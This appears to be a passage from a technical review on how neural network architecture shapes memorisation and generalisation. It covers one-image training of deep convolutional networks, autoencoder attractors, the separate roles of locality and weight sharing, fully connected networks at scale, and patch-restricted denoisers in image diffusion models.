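A further experiment helps to explain the change. A two-layer ReLU network produced speckled noise for new images when only its lower layer was trained, but tended to output the 7 when both layers were trained. If the upper layer keeps its random weights, it holds no information about the training image, so an input at right angles to the 7 gives a random result. Training the upper layer stores information about the 7 in weights that affect every output.

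### Why the training image matters for a convolution

A convolutional layer can learn much more from one image because each position acts as a separate training example for the same filter. How much it learns depends on the image.

Take a signal of three numbers and a filter with weights (a, b, c). Each output is a times the left neighbour, plus b times the number itself, plus c times the right neighbour, with zeros beyond the ends. The identity function requires (a, b, c) = (0, 1, 0). The two training signals below give different equations:

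| Output position | Training signal (0, 1, 0) | Training signal (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | c = 0 | b = 1 |
| Middle | b = 1 | a = 0 |
| Right | a = 0 | 0 = 0 |

Training on the signal (0, 1, 0) determines all three weights, so the layer learns the identity function exactly. With (1, 0, 0), the weight c multiplies only zeros, so its gradient is always zero and it keeps its initial value. If that value is 0.3, the trained layer turns the new input (0, 1, 0) into (0.3, 1, 0).

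A fully connected layer for the same signals has nine weights. Training on either signal sets three of them and leaves the other six at their initial values. Replacing this layer with a convolution reduces the number of untrained weights from six to zero for one signal and to one for the other, so the effect of the architecture depends on the data even in a network this small.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for one convolutional layer. With high probability, the mean squared error is at most

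Õ(m(m/C − r)/C)

where m is the number of weights, C is the number of colour channels in the image, and r is the number of linearly independent patches that the filter covers. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. In the example, m/C − r is 0 for the first signal and 1 for the second. Adding a blank margin to an image doesn't lower the bound, because the extra patches contain nothing new.

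The formula shows why a single image can't fully determine a large filter. A 28×28 greyscale image has 784 patches. A 5×5 filter has 25 weights, so 25 independent patches are enough to determine it. A 29×29 filter has 841 weights, more than 784 patches can determine. A 57×57 filter has 3,249, so at least 2,465 combinations of its weights stay at their initial values whatever the image contains. However, the theorem covers only one layer and predicts leftover noise, so it doesn't explain why a deeper network would output a clean 7.

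### Depth, filter size, channels and image size

Convolutional networks with up to five layers copied new images fairly accurately, apart from artefacts at the borders. Networks of intermediate depth produced outlines, like an edge detector. At about 15 layers, the outputs began to resemble the 7, and the 20-layer network produced a 7 for every input. According to the paper's abstract, networks of up to 10 layers generalise, so the exact limit depends on how much distortion one accepts.

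| Change | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| More layers, fully connected | Noise, then the 7 |
| More layers, convolutional | The identity, then outlines, then the 7 |
| Filters from 5×5 to 57×57, 5 layers | Increasingly blurred copies, then the 7 |
| 3 channels instead of 128, 5 layers | Outlines, often with the centre missing |
| 1,024 channels instead of 128, 5 layers | Still the identity |
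| 1,024 channels instead of 128, 20 layers | Still the 7 |
| Smaller training image | Closer to the 7 at the same depth |
| Connections that skip layers, fully connected | Much closer to the identity |

The number of weights can't explain these results. The five-layer network with 1,024 channels has 78.7 million weights and learned the identity function, while the 20-layer network with 128 channels has 7.4 million and learned the constant function.

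The results for three channels are harder to interpret. The five-layer network reproduced the training image correctly, so its training had worked. But networks with six and eight layers behaved very differently from those with five and seven, and deeper ones didn't converge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a network with so few channels is more likely to start from an unlucky set of random weights.

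Receptive field size is a possible mediator, because extra layers and larger filters both increase it. A stack of L layers with k×k filters has a receptive field L(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide, which is 81 pixels for both 20 layers of 5×5 filters and five layers of 17×17 filters. Yet with five layers, the researchers describe a strong bias towards the constant function only for filters large enough to cover the whole image. Receptive field size therefore doesn't seem to be the full explanation.

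Some shallow networks couldn't have learned the constant function. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so on a blank input, pixels can differ only because of their distance to the border. Each layer of 5×5 filters extends the border's effect by two pixels, so five layers extend it by ten. This leaves the central 8×8 pixels of the output unaffected, so they must all have the same value and can't form the middle of a 7. The network needs at least seven layers for the border to affect every pixel.

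The five-layer network therefore succeeds partly because its architecture rules out the memorising solution. Architectures with seven or more layers do not rule it out, but the move towards the 7 began only at about 15 layers. Between those depths, training must have favoured other solutions for a different reason.

The border may also explain the effect of image size. Zhang and colleagues argue that a smaller image constrains the solution less because the network has fewer pixels to fit. But on a 14×14 image, four layers are enough for the border to affect every pixel, so a shallower network can also represent the constant function. Adding a wide blank margin to the training image would help to separate the two explanations, because it moves the border further from the image content without adding independent patches.

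The initialisation and the optimiser also mattered. Shallow networks tended towards the identity function under every initialisation scheme tested, but one common scheme, Kaiming initialisation, produced heavy artefacts. Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2021), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, found that the size of the initial weights alone can move a network from generalising well to memorising. Different optimisers led to very different solutions. The depth results for the 7 looked the same in two further runs, which is reassuring for such a large effect, but two runs are too few to measure small effects.

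### How a deep convolutional network comes to ignore its input

Zhang and colleagues propose that deep convolutional networks memorise because the middle layers lose information about the input image. Random filters blur an image a little at each layer. In a shallow network, enough of the image reaches the output for training to connect the two. In a very deep network, the last layers receive almost no useful information about the input, so it is easier to train them to produce the 7 without using it.

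To test this, they passed MNIST digits through networks trained on the single 7 and recorded each layer's responses. They then classified each test digit by a vote among labelled digits, giving more weight to those with similar responses. In an untrained 20-layer network, the responses beyond the sixth layer were useless for classifying the digits. In trained networks, the error rate rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output. Training the 20-layer network slightly improved classification from its first few layers, but the network still output the 7 for every input.

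Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so it can't restore information that has disappeared. Given the partial recovery, the middle layers therefore must have kept some information about the digit in a form that the simple classifier couldn't use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their measurements support the claim that the image becomes harder to use, but not that it is literally lost.

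The evidence for how the network draws the 7 is better. Pictures of the intermediate layers show the digit growing inwards from the borders over the last several layers. On larger test images, the 7 changed smoothly and stayed aligned with the corners. When the researchers fed test images directly into the top ten of the network's 20 layers, those layers already began to draw a 7.

Vanishing gradients are a rival explanation. The gradient can shrink as training passes it back through many layers, so that the early layers hardly change. Three findings count against this as the whole story:

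- A 20-layer convolutional network did learn the identity function when it trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits, as did one with 24 layers.
- The early layers of the 20-layer network trained on one image changed less than the later ones, but they did change.
- Fully connected ReLU networks began to favour the constant function at three hidden layers, where the gradient had not vanished.

The 60,000-digit result shows that gradients can train a network this deep, but slow learning in the early layers could still make a network trained on one image more likely to learn the constant function. With one image, the last layers can remove the whole error by drawing the 7 whatever the input, and the gradient then falls to zero in every layer. No single drawing fits 60,000 different digits, so the early layers keep receiving a gradient until the network uses its input.

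Skip connections pushed fully connected networks strongly towards the identity function, but this result fits either explanation, because the connections carry both the image forwards and the gradient backwards. Raising the learning rate of the early layers alone would be more informative, because it should move the network towards the identity function if slow learning in those layers is the problem.

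### Downsampling as a substitute for depth

Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied a similar problem at about the same time in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, often through a narrow middle layer. The paper begins with a single linear layer whose weights start at zero. The leftover term W⁰x⊥ is then zero, so the output for any input is a multiple of the training image. With several training images, the output is a weighted sum of them.

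They count this as memorisation, although it isn't a constant function. In the two-dimensional example, a network with zero initial weights would map (0, 1) to (0, 0) and (2, 0) to (2, 0).

A linear convolutional network needs depth to memorise in this sense, because every output pixel has to depend on every input pixel. A 3×3 filter reaches only one pixel in each direction, so the network needs at least s − 1 layers for an image s pixels wide. Adding more filters to each layer doesn't lower this minimum.

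Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked this by training linear networks on two random 3×3 images. Such a network is equivalent to one matrix. If it has memorised the two images, two of the matrix's eigenvalues are 1 and the others are close to 0. A third eigenvalue near 1 means the network still passes on content unrelated to the training images.

| Layers | Third eigenvalue, 1 filter per layer | Third eigenvalue, 128 filters per layer |
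|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Going from two layers to eight had a large effect, while using 128 times as many filters had a small one. This agrees with the results for 1,024 channels in *Identity Crisis*.

As a rule of thumb, Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate that a linear network with one 3×3 filter per layer needs about s⁴/9 layers to memorise an s×s image, enough to give it as many weights as one fully connected layer. A network for 7×7 images did memorise with the predicted 267 layers. For 28×28 images the rule gives over 68,000 layers, but the ReLU networks in *Identity Crisis* learned a constant function with 20, so the rule doesn't carry over to networks with activation functions and many channels.

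Downsampling greatly reduces the depth needed. A filter that moves several pixels at a time produces a smaller image, so later layers can connect distant parts of it more easily. If a network shrinks the image to a single pixel per channel, it is equivalent to a fully connected one. In a less extreme case, a linear network reduced a 32×32 photograph of a dog to 4×4 and then applied the 29 layers that the rule gives for that size. Given random noise, it output a multiple of the photograph.

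Downsampling can therefore cause memorisation, but it isn't necessary for it. The convolutional networks in *Identity Crisis* kept the full resolution throughout, and the deep ones still memorised.

### Training images as attractors

A network can be close to the identity function and still store its training images. Suppose f(x) = 0.99x + 0.01 and the training example is x = 1. The function maps 2 to 1.99, nearly a copy of the input. But if each output becomes the next input, the distance to 1 shrinks by 1% every time and is about 0.00004 after 1,000 rounds. The training example is an attractor, a point that nearby inputs approach when the function is applied repeatedly. In several dimensions, a training example that the network reproduces exactly is an attractor if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the input, is below 1 in absolute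 value at that example.

In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained a fully connected autoencoder on 500 small ImageNet photographs until the error was almost zero. All 500 became attractors. Repeatedly feeding the autoencoder's output back into it, starting from each of 40,000 test photographs and 20,000 images of noise, always led to a training image.

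They also varied depth and width in autoencoders trained on 100 MNIST digits. The number of digits that became attractors was:

| Hidden layers | 128 units per layer | 256 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 16 | 22 | 38 | 49 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

Depth again had a larger effect than width, which made a substantial difference only at intermediate depths. The result also depended on the task. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units stored none of the digits as attractors, but when the researchers trained it to output the next digit in a sequence of all 100, it could reproduce the whole sequence.

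Architecture alone doesn't create attractors, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove for a network with one hidden layer and one training example. Their illustration uses two hidden units with a sigmoid activation, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each unit has an input weight v and an output weight u, and the network reproduces the training example if uφ(v) = 1/2. The relevant eigenvalue is vφ′(v)/φ(v). Gradient descent from u = v = 1 ends at v ≈ 0.93 and u ≈ 0.70, where the eigenvalue is 0.26, so the training example is an attractor. The weights v = −2 and u ≈ 4.19 also fit the example, but the eigenvalue is −1.76, so applying the network repeatedly moves nearby inputs away from it. Both solutions have the same architecture, so whether the example becomes an attractor depends on which one training reaches.

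*Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020) extends the theory to very wide sigmoid networks trained on several examples. The examples become attractors when the inputs have a large enough norm.

These results complicate the contrast that *Identity Crisis* draws between memorisation and generalisation. In the 2018 paper by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, an autoencoder trained on 50,000 digits reproduced new digits with a mean squared error of only 0.0016, but applying it repeatedly to some of them still led to training images. A test that applied this autoencoder only once would classify it as close to the identity function.

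The 2019 paper also objects to treating the identity function as generalisation, because a network can implement it without training. It suggests that an autoencoder generalises if it can restore damaged versions of its training images. By that standard, a network with attractors generalises and the identity function doesn't. This definition is reasonable for a memory system, but the one in *Identity Crisis* is more useful for studying inductive bias, because it separates learning a rule that works on new images from reproducing the training images.

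### From one image to ordinary training

One-image experiments show that changing one component can change the learned function even when the data and training recipe stay the same. They can't show how much that component affects memorisation in ordinary training, where a constant function doesn't fit the data. When trained on two or three digits, the deep networks in *Identity Crisis* output mixtures of them. When trained on 60,000, the 20-layer convolutional network learned the identity function, while fully connected networks copied new digits but failed on other kinds of image. The difference between five and 20 convolutional layers therefore shrinks with more data, but the difference between convolutional and fully connected networks persists.

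Copying an image is also an unusual task because the network has to preserve every pixel, whereas a classifier has to discard most of them. A component that loses information in the network's middle layers could therefore harm copying but help classification.

In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) studied attractors in networks trained on larger data sets. They trained 30 convolutional autoencoders on standard image sets and varied the width of the narrowest layer from 2 to 512 numbers. Networks with widths from 2 to 16 had attractors that closely resembled training images, and they made larger errors on new images than the wider networks did. These narrow networks were too constrained to fit the data well, so overfitting can't be the cause.

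In a network of width 128, the attractors resembled training images most closely early in training and less so as the test error fell. Fumero and colleagues interpret this as memorisation followed by generalisation. But at the start every input led to the same attractor, so the network can't have been storing many separate images then. They measure the similarity between an attractor and the nearest training image, which can also be high when the attractor is a typical digit that the network hasn't copied. Comparing the attractors with held-out images would help to rule this out.

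*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports the opposite order in diffusion models, which generalise first and start to copy training images later, after a number of training steps roughly proportional to the size of the training set. Training on a very small set may therefore reveal a bias that would not appear before ordinary training stops.

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) describes a close parallel to the few-image case, a small ReLU network that learned to remove noise from five celebrity portraits. The network stored the portraits in the columns of its first weight matrix, as a theorem in the paper predicts for training images that are sufficiently distinct.

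Finding attractors in a full diffusion model takes more care. Turning an image completely into noise erases it, so the next image is a new sample. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) avoids this by repeatedly adding a limited amount of noise and removing it. Moderate amounts of noise led to simple memorised images such as logos and web templates, and larger amounts led to more detailed ones.

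These studies extend the work on attractors, but they don't replicate the effects of depth and filter size in *Identity Crisis*. A useful replication would train 5-layer and 20-layer networks on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 images with many seeds, and record how many images it takes for the deeper network to stop memorising.

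## Separating locality from weight sharing in convolutional networks

In *Identity Crisis*, convolutional networks still copied unfamiliar images better than fully connected networks after both had trained on 60,000 digits. But convolutional layers differ from fully connected layers in both locality and weight sharing. Researchers can separate the two with a locally connected layer, which connects each unit to a small neighbourhood of the input, as a convolutional layer does, but gives each position its own weights.

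Suppose the input is a 32×32 colour image, with three numbers per pixel, and the layer produces 64 channels of the same height and width. With 3×3 filters, each output depends on 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 inputs.

| Layer | Local | Shared weights | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Yes | Yes | 27 × 64 | 1,728 |
| Locally connected | Yes | No | 27 × 64 × 1,024 positions | 1,769,472 |
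| Convolutional, image-sized filters | No | Yes | 3,072 × 64 | 196,608 |
| Fully connected | No | No | 3,072 × 65,536 | 201,326,592 |

Locality removes about 99% of the fully connected layer's weights, and weight sharing then reduces the remaining number by a factor of 1,024. The fourth layer shares weights without locality, using image-sized filters that wrap around the edges. Without this layer, a researcher can measure the effect of adding locality and the effect of then adding sharing, but not whether the two interact.

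### The two constraints on photographs

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, compared three of the four designs. The deep version had eight convolutional layers and the shallow version had one, each followed by two fully connected layers. Neyshabur then replaced the convolutional layers with locally connected or fully connected ones. These are the test accuracies after 4,000 epochs, where SVHN is a set of house-number photographs:

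| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 89.79% | 62.26% | 95.86% |
| Deep, locally connected | 86.07% | 55.71% | 95.85% |
| Deep, fully connected | 63.62% | 35.51% | 90.97% |
| Shallow, convolutional | 87.05% | 62.51% | 93.38% |
| Shallow, locally connected | 85.86% | 62.03% | 93.98% |
| Shallow, fully connected | 78.63% | 51.43% | 91.80% |

On CIFAR-10, locality added 22.5 percentage points to the deep network's test accuracy, and weight sharing added another 3.7. In the shallow network, they added 7.2 and 1.2 points. Neyshabur concludes that the main benefit of convolution comes from local connections. If all these networks fit their training data, each gain in test accuracy is an equal reduction in average counterfactual memorisation, so locality would account for most of that reduction too.

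The experiment probably underestimates the effect of weight sharing. Neyshabur trained with data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Augmentation that shifts an image presents the same feature to filters at different positions, so a locally connected network can learn from the data some of what weight sharing builds in. Sharing also affects few of the weights in the shallow networks. The convolutional network has 138 million weights and the locally connected network has 147 million, nearly all in the fully connected layers.

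Neyshabur also claims that the benefit of depth disappears without weight sharing, but the results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, extra depth added 2.7 points to the convolutional network and 0.2 to the locally connected one, but on SVHN it added about 2 points to both.

### Removing the constraints partway through training

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, used the fact that a convolutional network is a special case of a fully connected one to find out when the constraints matter. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and saved copies along the way. They rewrote each copy as a fully connected network that computed exactly the same function, then trained it for another 100 epochs with every weight free to change.

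The convolutional network reached about 72% accuracy. A fully connected network with ordinary random initial weights reached 57.5% (the paper also gives a figure of about 55%). The results for the converted networks depended on the time of the switch:

- Converting before any training gave about 62.5%.
- Converting after about 20 epochs gave slightly higher accuracy than the convolutional network itself.
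- Converting near the end left the accuracy about the same as the convolutional network's.

Accuracy rose during further training no matter when the constraints were removed, so they did not have to hold throughout training to keep the network away from worse solutions. They also did more than supply good initial weights, because converting the network before training closed only about a third of the gap. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first 20 epochs or so, when the constraints led gradient descent to a region that it did not leave afterwards.

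The weights support this interpretation. In the converted networks, connections outside the original neighbourhoods never made up more than 8% of the total weight norm, compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. These new connections formed faint silhouettes of objects. On their own they were useless for classification, but they improved accuracy when combined with the original filters.

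The converted networks' small advantage over the convolutional network is less certain, because they trained with a learning rate of 0.01 while the convolutional network stayed at 0.1, and lowering the learning rate late in training often raises accuracy. d'Ascoli and colleagues found a similar pattern with Adam, which is closely related to AdamW, so the learning rate is less likely to be the whole explanation. Continuing the convolutional network from epoch 20 at the lower rate would test this directly. The comparison with the ordinary fully connected network does not have this problem, because that network also used the lower rate.

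Conversion removed locality and weight sharing together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered early on. Converting first to a locally connected network, and later to a fully connected one, would separate their effects.

### Learning local structure from the training rule or the data

A network can also learn locality that its architecture does not impose. Neyshabur trained the shallow fully connected network with β-LASSO, which adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight and, after each step, sets to zero any weight smaller than a threshold. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 78.63% to 85.19%, close to the 85.86% of the locally connected network. Most of the remaining connections in each filter came from one small area of the image.

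The penalty favours few connections but does not specify which pixels are neighbours. That information must come from the training images, possibly with help from augmentation, which uses an image's spatial layout to crop or shift it. Ordinary SGD learned dense filters even with augmentation, so augmentation alone was not enough to produce local ones.

β-LASSO did not learn weight sharing, and Neyshabur gives a theoretical reason why this is harder. A bound on the generalisation gap depends on how many bits it takes to describe the network. Setting weights to zero shortens the description. Making weights equal saves little unless the pattern of equal weights is itself simple, because the description also has to specify which weights match.

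Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, obtained local filters without any penalty. They trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units to distinguish two classes of artificial 28×28 images. In one class, the brightness varied over shorter distances than in the other. They made the images by drawing correlated Gaussian noise and pushing each pixel's value towards one of two extremes, which creates sharp edges.

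The network classified over 98% of new images correctly, and about half of its hidden units became local. Ingrosso and Goldt measured locality by

IPR(w) = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

where w is the list of a unit's weights. A unit connected to a single pixel scores 1, and one with equal weights on all 784 pixels scores 1/784, or about 0.0013.

They then changed only the data, using Gaussian control images with the same average correlation between every pair of pixels but no sharp edges. The network classified these almost as well, but none of its units became local. This is good causal evidence that statistics beyond pairwise correlations, such as those created by sharp edges, produce the local filters. In further experiments, the local units together covered the whole image and resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The network had therefore learned approximate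 weight sharing, although nothing forced the filters to be equal.

These were artificial images with the same statistics at every position, and the networks trained on an unlimited supply or a very large set of them. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks had not previously developed convolutional structure on classification tasks without specially designed regularisation.

### How many examples the constraints save

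*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proved that the gap between the numbers of training examples the two architectures need can grow without limit. In the paper's main task, the input is 2d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the label indicates whether the first d numbers have a larger sum of squares than the last d. The number of examples a fully connected network needs grows at least as fast as d², while the number a two-layer convolutional network needs does not depend on d.

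The proof uses a symmetry of training. Rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way does not change the predictions of a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights trained by SGD, apart from random variation between seeds. Learning the task is therefore as hard as learning every rotated version of it. Specifying a rotation takes on the order of d² numbers, and each label supplies at most one bit of information.

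A simpler task in the paper shows how this happens. Each input has d entries, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. Two inputs are at right angles if their non-zero entries are in different positions. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of the test inputs are at right angles to every training example. The network's prediction for these inputs can't depend on the sign, so it is wrong half the time, and the overall error is at least 25%. A layer that applies one shared weight to every entry can learn the task from one example.

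The d² result holds for SGD with any learning-rate schedule, with or without momentum and weight decay. It does not cover Adam or a penalty on absolute values like the one in β-LASSO, because these treat each weight separately and so give the original pixels a special role that rotation would destroy. For such methods, Li and colleagues prove a weaker result on a different task, distinguishing two adjacent white pixels from two with a gap between them. With 1,000 pixels, a fully connected network needs at least 100 examples to reduce its average error to 25%, while nine are enough for a convolutional network to learn the task perfectly with 99% probability.

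These theorems compare networks that differ in both locality and weight sharing. Other theoretical work separates the two and finds that the value of sharing depends on where the informative pattern can appear. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020), the label depends on a pattern in a short run of consecutive inputs, and locally connected networks learn it as well as convolutional ones. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024) instead places the pattern in one of several patches, so a locally connected network has to learn it separately for each patch. The network's disadvantage is a factor roughly equal to the number of patches, according to the summary in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026).

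Favero and colleagues (2021) studied how fast the error falls as the training set grows. If the error after training on n examples is proportional to n^(−β), halving it takes 4 times as much data when β is 0.5 and 1,024 times as much when β is 0.1. They found that, for the kernels that describe very wide networks, β depends on locality and not on the translation invariance that weight sharing provides. Weight sharing could still reduce the number of examples needed by a constant factor, but locality would matter more as the data set grew. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, reports that very wide convolutional networks adapt to the spatial scale of a local target, and so avoid the steep growth in the number of examples normally needed for high-dimensional inputs.

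However, results from very wide networks may underestimate the benefit of weight sharing. d'Ascoli and colleagues cite earlier work in which sharing substantially improved networks of ordinary width but had no effect in the limit of infinite width.

### Results since 2025

Mori and Weber derived equations for the whole course of training in networks that do learn features. In their model, a small convolutional network called the teacher generates the labels. The input has P positions with D numbers at each. Two other networks, one convolutional and one locally connected, learn to reproduce the teacher's output from a stream of new examples.

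If the positions are independent, the locally connected network follows the same path as the convolutional one but takes P times as many steps, because each example contributes P gradients to the shared filter, one per position, and only one to each separate filter.

Correlation between positions can reverse this advantage. With noisy labels and a constant learning rate η, the error does not fall to zero even after very long training. For small η, it approaches

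convolutional: (ησ²/π) [P/√(1 + 2T) + P(P − 1)c/√((1 + T)² − T²c²)]

locally connected: (ησ²/π) P/√(1 + 2T)

where σ is the size of the noise, T measures the size of the teacher's weights, and c is the correlation between any two positions. With P = 4, T = 1 and c = 0.5, the convolutional network's error is 2.3 times as high. A shared filter makes similar mistakes at correlated positions, so they add up, while the mistakes of separate filters are independent and partly cancel.

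The reversal depends on the learning rate. When Mori and Weber chose the best constant rate for each network, the locally connected network had the lower error after short training, and the convolutional network had the lower error after long training. An experiment with a single learning rate and stopping time could therefore show weight sharing either lowering or raising error.

They studied locality by giving the convolutional learner a larger filter than the teacher's. If the teacher's filter covers one position and the learner's covers three, the learner can place the correct weights in any of the three equally well. Training reaches a plateau and leaves it only after small random differences in the initial weights have grown. The number of examples needed then grows as D log D instead of D. This increase is modest compared with the factor of P for weight sharing, whereas locality had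 the larger effect in Neyshabur's experiments. However, unlike photographs, the model's inputs have no edges or other local features, and all their positions are equally correlated.

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) also found a large effect of weight sharing. The networks were trained on artificial sequences in which rules combine small units into larger ones. Their loss fell in steps as they learned successive levels of the hierarchy. Locally connected and convolutional networks reached the first two steps at about the same time, but the locally connected ones took much longer to reach the third and fourth.

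This does not necessarily contradict the finding by d'Ascoli and colleagues that the constraints matter mainly early in training. Their converted networks had already learned with shared weights and started from the resulting filters, whereas the locally connected networks in the 2025 experiment had never trained with shared weights.

*Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) argues that sparse, local connections are essential to one regularising effect of gradient descent. The effect arises because gradient descent with a given step size can settle only where the loss is not too sharply curved. It remains in a network with small receptive fields but no weight sharing or pooling. The paper's conclusion covers only this source of regularisation, so weight sharing could still reduce the number of training examples needed in other ways.

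None of these studies directly measured the memorisation of individual examples. Mori and Weber's equations can't address it, because each example appears only once in training.

### Whether scale removes the need for built-in bias

A common objection to studying these constraints is that a large enough network with enough data doesn't need them. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, tested this with fully connected networks of up to 124 million weights. They pretrained some networks on ImageNet-21k, which has about 12 million images, before training them further on each target data set.

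| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, 6 blocks, no pretraining or augmentation | 58.1% | 8.7% |
| MLP, 6 blocks, augmentation only | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| MLP, 6 blocks, pretraining only | 69.9% | 15.2% |
| MLP, 6 blocks, pretraining and augmentation | 91.5% | 38.7% |
| MLP, 12 blocks, pretraining and augmentation | 94.2% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-18, a convolutional network, augmentation only | 93.2% | 69.7% |

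Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. On CIFAR-10, the largest MLP overtook ResNet-18, but only the MLP had the 12 million extra images. On ImageNet, it remained far behind, though ResNet-18 had the advantage of full-resolution images while the MLPs used 64×64 versions. Averaging the MLP's predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised its ImageNet accuracy to 51.5%, which suggests that it had trouble with objects away from the centre.

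Augmentation accounts for much of the MLPs' success. Without it, an MLP pretrained on 12 million images did worse on both data sets than one trained with augmentation and no pretraining. Cropping and flipping images while keeping their labels trains the network to ignore those changes, which Bachmann and colleagues describe as an indirect inductive bias. They also found that augmentation made the learned filters more local. So the MLPs still relied on human knowledge about images, but most of it came from the training procedure instead of the architecture.

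The lack of built-in structure also changes how best to divide computation between model size and number of examples. The best number of weights in an MLP grew as the 0.35 power of the computation available, and the best number of examples as the 0.65 power. With 100 times as much computation, an MLP should therefore have about 5 times as many weights and 20 times as many examples. For transformers, earlier work suggests about 10 times as many of each.

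*On the Interplay between Scale and Inductive Bias in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a practical reason for the rise of the transformer, which has less built-in bias than earlier designs. Transformers process a sequence in parallel, which let researchers train larger networks on more data. Their success is therefore weak evidence that less bias is better in itself, because network size and the amount of data changed along with the architecture.

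## Testing a proposed mechanism in image diffusion models

Mechanisms are easier to test in image diffusion models because researchers can work out exactly what a perfectly trained network would do. Such a network could only reproduce its training images. Real models usually generate new ones, so something must keep them from fitting their training objective perfectly. One explanation is that convolution limits how much of the image each output pixel depends on. A rival explanation is that this limit comes from the data.

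### Training and generation

To train a diffusion model, a researcher takes a training image x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and trains a network f to recover x from the noisy image. The loss is the average squared error over training images, noise samples and noise levels:

L(f) = E‖f(x + σε, σ) − x‖²

where ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1. Many models also shrink the image as the noise grows, or predict the noise instead of the image, but one can convert these versions into this one by rescaling.

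Generation starts from pure noise and lowers σ in steps. In the deterministic version of the method, a step from σ to a smaller value σ′ replaces the noisy image y with

f(y, σ) + (σ′/σ)(y − f(y, σ))

The step keeps the network's prediction and shrinks the estimated noise. For example, if a pixel has the value 3 at σ = 2 and the network predicts 1, a step to σ′ = 1 changes the pixel to 2. In the last step σ′ is 0, so the generated image is the network's final prediction.

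### Why the exact minimiser copies

Suppose the training set contains N images, x₁ to x_N. Any of them could have produced a given noisy image y. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that y came from xᵢ is

wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The expected loss for this y is Σ wᵢ‖f − xᵢ‖². Setting its derivative to zero gives the best prediction, a weighted average of the training images:

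D(y) = Σ wᵢ(y) xᵢ

Gaussian noise can produce any y, so this formula determines the prediction everywhere. The loss therefore has a single minimiser, known as the ideal denoiser.

For a training set of two one-pixel images with values −1 and 1, the ideal denoiser is D(y) = tanh(y/σ²). For y = 0.2, it predicts 0.20 at σ = 1 and 0.9999 at σ = 0.2. As σ approaches zero, the nearest training image gets all the weight, so the final prediction is a copy of it. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) describes this as positive feedback. The closer the noisy image is to a training image, the more weight that training image gets, and the further the next step moves the noisy image towards it.

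The ideal denoiser generates only the N training images, each with probability 1/N. It copies them because it fits a finite sample exactly. If the average covered all possible photographs instead, the same formula would produce new photographs.

### Denoisers restricted to patches

Kamb and Ganguli propose that locality and translation equivariance, which comes from weight sharing, keep convolutional networks from learning the ideal denoiser. Researchers have separated these two properties in classifiers by using locally connected layers. Kamb and Ganguli do it mathematically, imposing each property as a constraint on f and solving for the function with the lowest loss.

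Let P_q y be the patch of the noisy image around pixel q. The three solutions for the value of pixel q are:

- Ideal: Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ(q), with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)
- Local: Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ(q), with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖P_q y − P_q xᵢ‖²/2σ²)
- Equivariant local: Σᵢ,ᵣ wᵢ,ᵣ xᵢ(r), with wᵢ,ᵣ proportional to exp(−‖P_q y − P_r xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

In each case the weights add up to 1. The ideal denoiser compares whole images, so every pixel uses the same weights. The local denoiser compares only the patch around q with the patches at the same position in the training images, so distant pixels can copy different images. The equivariant local denoiser compares that patch with patches at every position r, so an eye from the left of one photograph can appear on the right of a new one.

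Equivariance without locality would allow very little novelty, because the denoiser could only produce shifted copies of whole training images. Locality lets it combine parts of different training images.

Real convolutional networks usually pad the image with zeros at its border, which gives them information about the position of nearby pixels. Kamb and Ganguli therefore adjust the equivariant local denoiser so that it compares a patch at the border only with training patches that overlap the border in the same way.

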